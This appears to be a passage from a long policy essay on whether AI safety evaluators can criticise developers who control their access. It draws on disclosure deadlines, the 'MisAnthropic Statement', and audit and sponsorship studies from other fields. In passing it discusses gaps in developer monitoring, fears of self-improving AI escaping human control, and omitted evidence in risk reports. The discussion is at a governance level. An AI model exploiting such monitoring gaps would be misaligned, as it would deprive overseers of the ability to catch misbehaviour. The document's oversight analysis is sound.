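This advice would often make a model look more dangerous, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models with Codex, its own coding agent, because it expects many users to do the same. For comparisons between models, it recommends identical tasks, scoring and budgets, with either one shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen beforehand. These conditions are sensible, but they also give a developer whose model comes last more grounds for rejecting the result.

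The playbook is meant to inform national and international standards. Its list of what those standards should require covers the model, the budget and the checks for cheating, but not whether the developer approved the report or removed anything from it. An evaluator could follow every item on OpenAI's list without mentioning an approval right like the one OpenAI had over METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report.

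### Ranking developers without their consent

METR has tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but other organizations publish them regularly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, grades developers on safety, and Campos's SaferAI scores their risk management. Neither needs a developer's permission, because both can work from public documents.

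Numerical scores can show weaknesses that praise for relative progress hides. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports that SaferAI gave major developers' scaling policies between 1.9 and 2.2 out of 5 for specificity. A developer could truthfully advertise the top score in that group, even though the best policy got less than half marks.

Graders still depend on developers for some of their information. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies, and its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes OpenAI's answers. OpenAI wrote that METR, Apollo Research and others had added "an additional layer of validation for key risks", and gave its o3 model as an example. A grader would have to look elsewhere to learn that METR had complained of having relatively little time with o3. Outside testing can therefore make a developer's answers look better even when the testers were unhappy with the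 conditions.

A scorecard based on public documents also can't detect what a company leaves out of them. A grader who had only Anthropic's published August Risk Report could not have known how close the company's private estimate of its research speedup was to a factor of two.

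## When to raise a concern in private and when in public

Someone who learns what a company has left out of its reports still has to decide whom to tell. People who work on AI safety have argued about this for years, and the argument became heated in the autumn of 2026. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a clash between advocates who want to convince developers to stop advancing capabilities and advocates who want the developers they consider most responsible to stay in the lead. Those in the second group have a reason to complain to their preferred developer in private, since a public attack would help its rivals.

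### The case for private pressure

Developers make most of the decisions that affect the risk from their models, including what to train, how closely to monitor it and when to release it. A law that overrides those decisions may take years to pass, while an outsider the engineers trust may get a faulty monitor fixed in a week.

On this view, private influence can work even at a careless company. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, describes such a company in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). Its leaders care little about misalignment, but it employs about ten people who do. Those ten can only get measures adopted that need few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way. Outside researchers can help by working out which measures are worth asking for. A public campaign against the company would do little for the ten and might make their colleagues less willing to listen.

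Raising a concern in private works only if the person who hears it is willing and able to act on it. That is plausible for a broken monitor, which an engineer can fix without asking the chief executive, but much less plausible for a decision to delay a profitable release. The table compares some cases in which a developer changed its behavior after private or public pressure.

| Pressure | What followed | Another possible explanation |
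|---|---|---|
| Private: Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic released a later version | Anthropic's own tests might have led it to do the same |
| Private: investigators of the Hugging Face attack noted gaps in their evidence | OpenAI gave them about 1,000 more transcripts | OpenAI knew that the published report would mention the gaps |
| Public: Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements | Within a week, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity | OpenAI said it was already changing its exit documents |
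| Public: an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of extinction | Three days later, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access | The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier, and a similar promise from Anthropic |

OpenAI's exit agreements are the closest thing to a comparison of private and public objections to the same problem. When some employees objected privately to the threat to their equity, the company warned that it might exclude them from share sales. It gave way within days once the public knew. But private objections that succeed early don't become scandals, so newspapers mostly report cases where private pressure has already failed.

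The transcripts show how hard it is to separate raising a concern in private from raising it in public. The investigators made their request privately, in a draft they were going to publish. OpenAI might have been just as helpful if the investigators had been writing only for its executives, but nobody can tell from this case. Developers may listen to an evaluator's private advice mainly because the evaluator can also publish.

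Private successes are hard to verify. The developer may not want to admit that it needed the advice, and a nondisclosure agreement may forbid the evaluator from mentioning it. The evaluator can't easily know what the developer would have done without the advice. It also has a motive to believe that its advice mattered, because that belief justifies its silence. Outsiders know about Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 only because Anthropic published it.

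Developers' own private lobbying is equally hard to check. Critics have long heard that Anthropic opposes regulation more firmly in private than in public, but their sources declined to go on record about particular meetings. More solid evidence appeared in October 2026, when someone leaked to the press a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replied publicly within days that the draft turned Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this reply to mean that Anthropic would adjust details without seeing what was wrong with the bill as a whole. He objected that the bill would have overridden so much state law that passing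 it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Few people outside those offices could have raised that objection without the leak.

### The case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urged people who share this fear to say so without embarrassment. He argued that listeners notice a speaker's discomfort, so someone who acts ashamed of believing in the danger teaches others to dismiss it.

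Soares described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern anyone raised was that AI might help terrorists make biological weapons. The official turned out to have a bigger worry, that AI might improve itself beyond human control within a few years. If Soares is right, advisers who tone down their views to seem reasonable can end up sounding less worried than the politicians they advise, and can lose the support of people who would have agreed with them.

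This is only an anecdote from an advocate about an official he didn't name. Soares also pointed to the endorsements he and Eliezer Yudkowsky collected for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, some of them from former senior officials with no previous connection to the field. The endorsements show that a blunt message doesn't drive away all serious people, but we can't tell from them how many it does drive away, because people who dislike a book rarely endorse it.

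MIRI and PauseAI want governments to stop the most dangerous AI development, which developers are unlikely to do just because an outsider asks. Their case therefore depends on a frank warning winning enough support from voters and officials to constrain the companies. Private pressure is of little use to them because they object to the main thing the companies do.

The best recent evidence for raising concerns in public is Jacob Coxon's resignation. On September 9, 2026, Coxon announced in a post on X that he was leaving Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged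 in the following days, helped by chief executives who called for a slowdown. Coxon's post is unlikely to account for all of that attention, but it is hard to think of a private conversation with a comparable effect.

Attention doesn't necessarily lead to votes. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress that November, but more voters cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centers, which some voters may oppose because of electricity bills. Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs regulation of AI and data centers, spent money in six races, and its candidates won all of them. That is encouraging for campaigners, though the committee may have chosen races its candidates were likely to win anyway.

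Soares also accuses developers of toning down what they say in public. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he describes a September interview in which the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon and said that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon promptly denied. Two months later, Anthropic's prospectus for investors warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Investors can sue over a missing warning, so a prospectus has to list dangers that a television guest would rather not discuss. Still, someone who watched only the interview could easily have thought Anthropic was less worried than its prospectus indicated.

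Plain speech has drawbacks that Soares's argument doesn't remove. An evaluator that predicts disaster and turns out to be wrong will find it harder to be taken seriously next time. And the duty to speak plainly applies to whatever people believe, so a researcher who thinks the risk from current models is low, as METR said of Anthropic's in November, should say so, even if campaigners find it unhelpful.

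### Whether attackers help the people inside

Some people think the field needs both private and public pressure. Holly Elmore, who later founded PauseAI US, argued in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public* (2023) that campaigns aimed at the public would complement the work already under way inside companies and governments. On this view, a few groups should stay polite and keep their access while others remain free to attack, and the two kinds of group make each other more effective.

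For that to work, developers and the public must be able to tell the groups apart. If a developer reacts to a protest by cutting off METR's access, the protesters have hurt the people they meant to help. But if the developer decides that METR is a reasonable alternative to the protesters, it may give METR more access.

The sociologist Herbert Haines named this phenomenon "radical flank effects" in the 1980s. He found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organizations rose during the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent. But much else changed in that decade, and later researchers turned to experiments.

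*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reported two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, while the experimenters varied the aims and tactics of another group in the same movement. Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property or violence. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. Radical aims without radical tactics did not produce the effect.

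A British survey found something similar outside the laboratory. In November 2022, the campaign group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for a week. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 people before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of the charity. But the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time, so the protests may not have caused all of the 2.6-point rise.

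Radical tactics can also hurt the cause as a whole. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) and found that people supported a movement less when its members did things like block highways or vandalize property. A militant group might therefore lose supporters even if it wins some for more moderate groups.

These studies support the division of labor in AI safety less than they seem to. Most of the field's campaigners pursue radical aims, such as stopping AI development, through ordinary tactics such as open letters, lawful protests and lobbying. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical aims alone did not increase support for moderates. The experiments also measured the opinions of ordinary people, whereas METR needs a handful of executives to grant it access. No experiment has tested whether an executive who has just faced a crowd outside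 the office would welcome a polite evaluator or distrust everyone who worries about AI.

A division of labor also keeps evidence from the people who are free to use it. Groups inside a developer know the most and have the most to lose, while those outside can speak freely but have only public documents to draw on. METR's November assessment partly narrowed this gap by letting campaigners cite evidence about unreleased models that they couldn't have gathered themselves, though only the evidence Anthropic had left in. If the groups inside keep quiet to protect their access, the groups outside have to criticize the developer without the best evidence, and the developer can call them uninformed.

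### Private first, public by a deadline

Security researchers have had a similar argument for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, which warns users but also shows criminals how to attack them, or can tell only the company that made the program, which may then do nothing for years. Many researchers now report the flaw to the company privately and set a date on which they will publish it.

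Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, normally gives the company responsible for the software 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company releases a fix in that time, Project Zero waits up to 30 more days so that users can install it. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, the company gets only seven days. In 2025 the team also began to announce, within about a week of each private report, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires. The public then knows that the company has been told about a flaw, but not what the flaw is.

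The threat of publication seems to speed up repairs. By Project Zero's figures, companies took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier, though they may have improved for other reasons too. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that once a flaw was public, a company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment.

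Raising a concern privately first, then publicly if that fails, can work better than either method alone. Suppose, as a made-up example, that private requests solve 60% of problems and publication solves 30% of the rest. Trying both in order would solve 60% plus 12%, or 72%. The only drawback of the private stage is delay, so the main reason to skip it is that people would be in danger in the meantime.

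Northgate, the fictional evaluator, could use the same method for the nine days when a developer's monitoring was off. On June 1, its staff confirm the gap from system records and look for a backup. On June 3, Northgate sends the dates and evidence to the developer's heads of safety and security. It asks the developer to search any surviving records for signs of misbehavior and to install an alarm that goes off if monitoring stops again. It also says that it will publish on July 15, whatever happens. The developer should answer by July 1.

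If the developer finds a complete backup, Northgate checks it and publishes a short, reassuring account. If the developer makes the repairs but can't recover the records, Northgate says so publicly. If the developer hasn't answered by July 1, Northgate sends the letter and the evidence to a regulator, which can keep them confidential and may be able to demand a reply. On July 15, Northgate tells the public how long the gap lasted, what the developer did about it and what remains unknown. It leaves out anything that would help someone switch the monitoring off again.

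The fixed date helps Northgate's director as well as the public, because she no longer has to decide the night before publication whether this sentence is worth a quarrel with the developer. The developer also has less reason to see the report as hostile, since every developer gets the same treatment. That should make retaliation less likely, though Northgate would lose just as much if it happened.

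In software, a security researcher can usually find a flaw by studying a program that anyone can buy, and owes the company nothing. Northgate, however, learned about the nine days because the developer gave it access, and a nondisclosure agreement covers what it learned. Unless Northgate negotiated the right to publish before the work began, the developer could block every step after the private letter, perhaps including the report to the regulator. The *Right to Warn* letter asked developers to tolerate publication when other channels fail, but that promise would be to employees and would have no deadline.

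Ninety days would also be too long for many findings about AI. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, so a 90-day deadline set at the start could expire well after the announcement. An evaluator's deadline should fall before the developer's next decision to deploy the model, internally or publicly. Some problems can't be fixed. If an open-weight model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, its developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, and publishing the details on day 90 would be as harmful as publishing them on day one.

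Deadlines work worst when the problem is the company's strategy. Suppose Northgate concludes that the developer is building self-improving AI faster than anyone can make it safe. It could write privately to the chief executive, but the chief executive already knows the plan and has probably heard the objection many times. Engineers can't fix a strategy by July 15. The plan may not be secret either, because the company may be advertising it to investors. The concern is then a political disagreement, and the people who could change the outcome are investors, employees, lawmakers and voters.

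### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that Anthropic itself warns could concentrate power and escape human control. The signers also say that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, even though it has "quietly weakened" its promises and lobbied for "self-serving" regulation. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

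The Center for AI Safety organized the statement, but its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) opened by saying that the center had joined "a rare coalition of prominent figures" in signing, which makes the center sound like one participant among many. In the center's newsletter six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the center had led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

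The signers are an unusual mix. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and several Fields medalists. They also include Soares, three leaders of PauseAI organizations and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, who had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas. Two other signers are Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long been skeptical of AI catastrophe, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

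Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the coalition's members disagree on almost everything but all see a threat in a company that has persuaded itself that "its own dominance is the greater good." According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

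Such a broad coalition is hard to dismiss as one faction with a grudge, but its members could agree on very little. PauseAI wants governments to restrict AI far more, while Verdon wants far less restriction. Both could object to "self-serving" regulation because the statement doesn't define good regulation. The statement also contains no demand that Anthropic could meet, such as restoring the commitment to pause or publishing the evidence it removed from METR's assessment.

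The charge that Anthropic races to build what it fears is well supported. The company says it wants to remain at the frontier, and METR found its models improving about twice as fast as before. The word "quietly" is less well supported. Anthropic announced the February change openly, and Holden Karnofsky defended it at length under his own name, though critics had caught less conspicuous changes earlier. Its record on regulation is mixed, since it publicly endorsed SB 53, California's AI safety law, before circulating the draft bill that Mowshowitz attacked.

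Whether Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" depends on the comparison. SaferAI ranks it above the other developers it rates but gives it less than half of the available points. Three weeks before the statement, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company could be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment." The statement leaves out the first half of that judgment. Its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and that it singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason to criticize Anthropic's advertising, but a reader could conclude that its models are more dangerous than its rivals'.

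Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. If they expect the disaster to come from whichever company first builds self-improving AI, they may think Anthropic is ahead as much as they think it is careless.

The list doesn't show who refused to sign, or why. The site shows about 90 names, fewer than a tenth of the total, and none of them lists METR, Apollo Research or Redwood Research as an affiliation. Even if ten people from those organizations had signed and the site showed a random selection of names, there would be a nearly 40% chance that none of the ten appeared. The site presumably favors famous names, which makes the absence even less informative. Some people may also not have signed because no one asked them, their employer forbids signing, or they accept two of the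 charges but reject the third.

Some respectable reasons for declining to sign the statement have nothing to do with fear. Someone who wants the most responsible developer to stay in the lead, and thinks that developer is Anthropic, would expect the statement to help worse companies. An evaluator might decide that it couldn't credibly judge Anthropic's next risk report after signing a verdict on the whole company. That concern would apply even if Anthropic couldn't end the evaluator's access.

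The signers have their own interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor, and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks has advised xAI. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, depends on openly available models, which stricter rules might restrict. But the Center for AI Safety had relied heavily on money from Open Philanthropy, whose former leader now works at Anthropic. Any pressure this created didn't stop the center from organizing the harshest public attack on Anthropic by any major safety organization.

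Anthropic defended itself in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried "to create a race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision. It had answered Coxon similarly in September. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that the company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper said sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. By then the policy no longer committed Anthropic to pausing. Neither answer addresses the charge that Anthropic is racing toward something it considers dangerous. The usual defense is that someone else would build it less carefully. Soares replies that anyone who builds it for that reason must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it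 necessary.

The statement did not stop the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest on record. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters that day, and Coxon spoke to them. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion when trading closed and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. Neither figure measures what the signers achieved, because share prices move for many reasons. The signers were also trying to reach employees and the public, who may respond more slowly than the stock market.

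## Evidence from auditing, drug trials and social media research

Nobody has measured how often AI safety organizations hold back criticism of developers. But in other fields, researchers have compared watchdogs' reports with the facts, or with reports from less dependent people. The best of these studies is about factories in India, where economists sent a second team to measure emissions from the same chimneys.

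### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and wastewater, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The safeguards are strict on paper. A firm can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can revoke a firm's certificate for filing false reports.

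*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, the economists randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, regardless of the findings. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned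 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, were within the legal limit, but the rechecks found that only 41% were. The auditors had placed 73% of the readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the rechecks found only 19%. A reading that barely passes is less likely to attract a regulator's attention than a very low one. Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

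The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the experiment is especially useful for judging whether honest people can resist a bad incentive. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In the smaller set of readings that the colleges had rechecked, the difference within firms was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

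Factories in the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old system about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator rarely shut down a factory that was slightly over the limit, but often threatened to close one at ten times the limit or cut off its electricity. Truthful reports therefore reduced pollution where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

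The economists introduced the changes as a package, so the results can't be credited to any single change. Assigning auditors at random stopped factories from choosing a lenient one, but an assigned auditor could still have taken a bribe if nobody checked the readings. Higher pay covered the cost of doing the work, but without rechecks an auditor could have kept the money and made up the numbers. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that this bonus may have helped by itself. That evidence is weaker, because the bonus started for every auditor in the new system at the same time.

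### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has far more studies on this question, though most are less conclusive. The main summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. It combines 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). For example, if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51).

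Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug, so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. But their conclusions matched their results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies. Some of the bias thus seems to enter when researchers interpret their results.

The review has much less evidence on safety, which is what AI evaluators study. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. The ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsorship could have made harm results look better, worse or no different.

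Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable results, but risk ratios like these can't prove that, because companies choose which trials to pay for. A company that has seen promising early results for a drug will fund a large trial of it, while a university may test an old drug that nobody expects much from. The sponsored trials would then have better results even if everyone reported them honestly.

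*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) deals with much of this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs. Different sponsors often test the same two psychiatric drugs against each other, so the drugs' real merits should cancel out. According to Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. An important part of the explanation was publication bias, in which trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The silent exit in METR's Frontier Risk Report creates the same opportunity to leave disappointing results unpublished.

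Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* covers people who assess evidence that others have collected, which is closer to what METR does when it reviews an Anthropic risk report. It found no evidence that reviewers with financial conflicts reported different results, though only two studies had examined this. But their conclusions favored the treatment about twice as often as those of reviewers without conflicts (a ratio of 1.98, with an interval of 1.26 to 3.11). A reader who checked only the numbers in such a review might find nothing wrong with it.

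### Meta's election research

In 2020 Meta worked with outside academics to study how its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, affected that year's American presidential election. Unlike researchers paid by drug companies, the academics refused Meta's money. But Meta covered the costs of the research and provided access that they could not have got elsewhere.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, spent more than 500 hours observing meetings of Meta's research partnership with academics on the 2020 US election. He titled his 2023 *Science* article about it "Independence by Permission". He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics had decided how to design the studies and interpret the results. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the findings until a few weeks before publication. Wagner judged the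 work rigorous and trustworthy, but concluded that nobody should use the project as a model.

Wagner's reasons had to do with access. The academics never held the raw data about individual users and had to rely on Meta's researchers to run the analyses. Meta could reject requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it wouldn't let the academics invent new features to test. Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. The academics once asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

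An AI evaluator can have the same problem even when nobody lies. If someone switched off a developer's monitoring for nine days in April, and Northgate, the invented evaluator, asks only whether it failed in May, an engineer can honestly answer no.

Meta also influenced which results came out first. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyze and the most likely to get into a leading journal, so the academics had good reasons to agree. The first four papers appeared in July 2023. CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics' announcement, reported that algorithms strongly affected what people saw, but that changing them did not sway political attitudes. Many headlines suggested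 that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarization.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, presented their papers as further evidence that the platforms' key features did little harm to politics. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed with the journal. The researchers had delayed Clegg's statement until the papers were out, but they couldn't stop Meta from using their credibility to support a broader claim than they had made.

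It later emerged that Facebook had significantly changed its algorithm during the study. Heiss and Freiling (2026) note in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that the changes may have reduced polarizing content, and that the study's researchers acknowledged the changes could have affected their results. Other scientists could not simply repeat the study to check whether they had, because Meta had exclusive control of the data.

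While Wagner observed a single project, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) covers the wider field, examining 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Bak-Coleman, who led the study, has also mapped the funding of AI evaluators. The study found that 49% of the articles had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could learn of such a tie from only 20% of the articles. The study defines ties broadly. An article would count if one of its authors had recently written a paper with a Microsoft employee, even if the article itself was about Twitter.

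Industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves work. Companies may prefer questions that put the responsibility on users, or they may support scientists who were already asking those questions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations. The same uncertainty applies to AI evaluators, who publish more criticism of models and safeguards than of managers' decisions.

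### Facebook and the New York University researchers

Facebook had less control over a team at New York University, which studied political advertising without the company's permission. The team recruited more than 6,500 volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded which political ads Facebook showed them. In October 2020, less than three weeks before the election, Facebook demanded that the project stop, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020), but the researchers continued.

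In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. He wrote that the researchers had collected data by unauthorized means, and that Facebook had spent months trying to offer them data in a way that protected privacy. He also cited an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that required Facebook to run a privacy program.

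Facebook had reason to be careful, since it had settled with the Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion over an earlier privacy scandal that also involved an outside researcher's data. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had checked the extension and said that Facebook's privacy claims "simply do not hold water", according to The Verge's *Facebook's ban of third-party researchers 'deeply concerning'* (2021). The commission also, unusually, published a letter to Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's use of its order.

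Facebook's actions also fit poorly with its explanation. The Markup, a news organization that had publicly criticized the suspension, reported that Facebook left the browser extension running. Facebook instead disabled the researchers' personal accounts, which cut them off from the research tools it offered to the public. Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that they had to suspend investigations into vaccine misinformation and Facebook's role in the attack on the US Capitol.

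Other people lost access too. Laura Edelson, who led the research, said more than two dozen researchers and journalists had relied on the project's access, according to Gizmodo. Someone deciding whether to defy a company may therefore have to consider colleagues' work as well as their own.

### The Google critic at New America

The same worry about colleagues appeared at New America, a think tank in Washington, where money was at stake. Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had given New America $21 million over the years. Barry Lynn directed Open Markets, a New America program that campaigned against monopolies. In June 2017 he published a short statement praising the European Union for fining Google $2.7 billion.

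The statement disappeared from New America's website and returned a few hours later, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, which summarizes a New York Times story. The Times reported that Schmidt had complained about the statement to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter. A couple of days after the statement, Slaughter told Lynn that his program would have to leave, and she fired him at the end of August.

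Lynn said Google's reaction caused the expulsion. In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) called any suggestion that Google had lobbied for it "absolutely false". She said Lynn had repeatedly refused to be open and collegial with the rest of the institution, and that she had spent two months trying to turn Open Markets into an independent organization. She pointed out that Google had known the program's views for more than ten years. Google said it respected the independence of the groups it funded.

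Emails between Lynn and Slaughter don't settle the matter. In replies published by The Intercept (2017), Lynn denied behaving unprofessionally and told Slaughter he had understood that she was acting on Google's response. She wrote back that she was not. But a year earlier, when Open Markets was organizing a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren would attack monopolies, Slaughter had told Lynn in an email to "just THINK about how you are imperilling funding for others." She was about to meet Google's chief lobbyist and hoped to expand the relationship with Google.

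That sentence is better evidence about self-censorship than the firing, because Slaughter may have had good reasons to dismiss a difficult colleague. In her email, a manager asks a critic to consider how his work might hurt other people, and she doesn't mention any threat from Google. A less stubborn director might have dropped the senator from the program, and no one outside the organization would have known.

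### How closely AI evaluators resemble these cases

The table compares these cases with METR and Apollo Research on four features that could affect what a watchdog reports.

| Watchdog | Did the company choose it? | Did it need the company again? | Did the company control the evidence? | Did the company pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | Yes | Yes | Only partly; others could measure the pollution | Yes |
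| Researchers in sponsored drug trials | Usually | Often | Partly; others can test a drug once it is on sale | Yes |
| Academics in Meta's election study | Largely | Yes, to finish the papers | Yes | No |
| New York University team | No | Yes, for research tools | Partly; volunteers supplied some | No |
| New America | No | Yes, for donations | No | Yes, through donations |
| METR | Yes | Yes | Yes, for unreleased models | No fees, but free tokens |
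| Apollo Research | Yes | Yes | Yes, for unreleased models | Generally a market fee |

Apollo's position is most like that of the Gujarat auditors, because developers can choose it, pay it and decide whether to hire it again. Developers don't pay METR fees, so the Gujarat results and the drug trials are less relevant to it. But Meta controlled the evidence available to the academics who worked with it, even though it didn't pay them, and METR depends on developers for evidence in much the same way.

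The figures from Gujarat can't be applied directly to METR or Apollo. The Gujarat auditors competed mainly on price, for reports that the regulator hardly read. METR and Apollo publish under their own names for readers who include hostile critics, and a fabricated result could ruin them. The auditors also made up numbers, whereas the documented problem in AI evaluation is omission. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputations when there are only a few of them, but add that American experience suggests this isn't enough without a regulator's oversight. Still, the same Gujarat firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so an evaluator's good character is only a partial answer to worries about its dependence.

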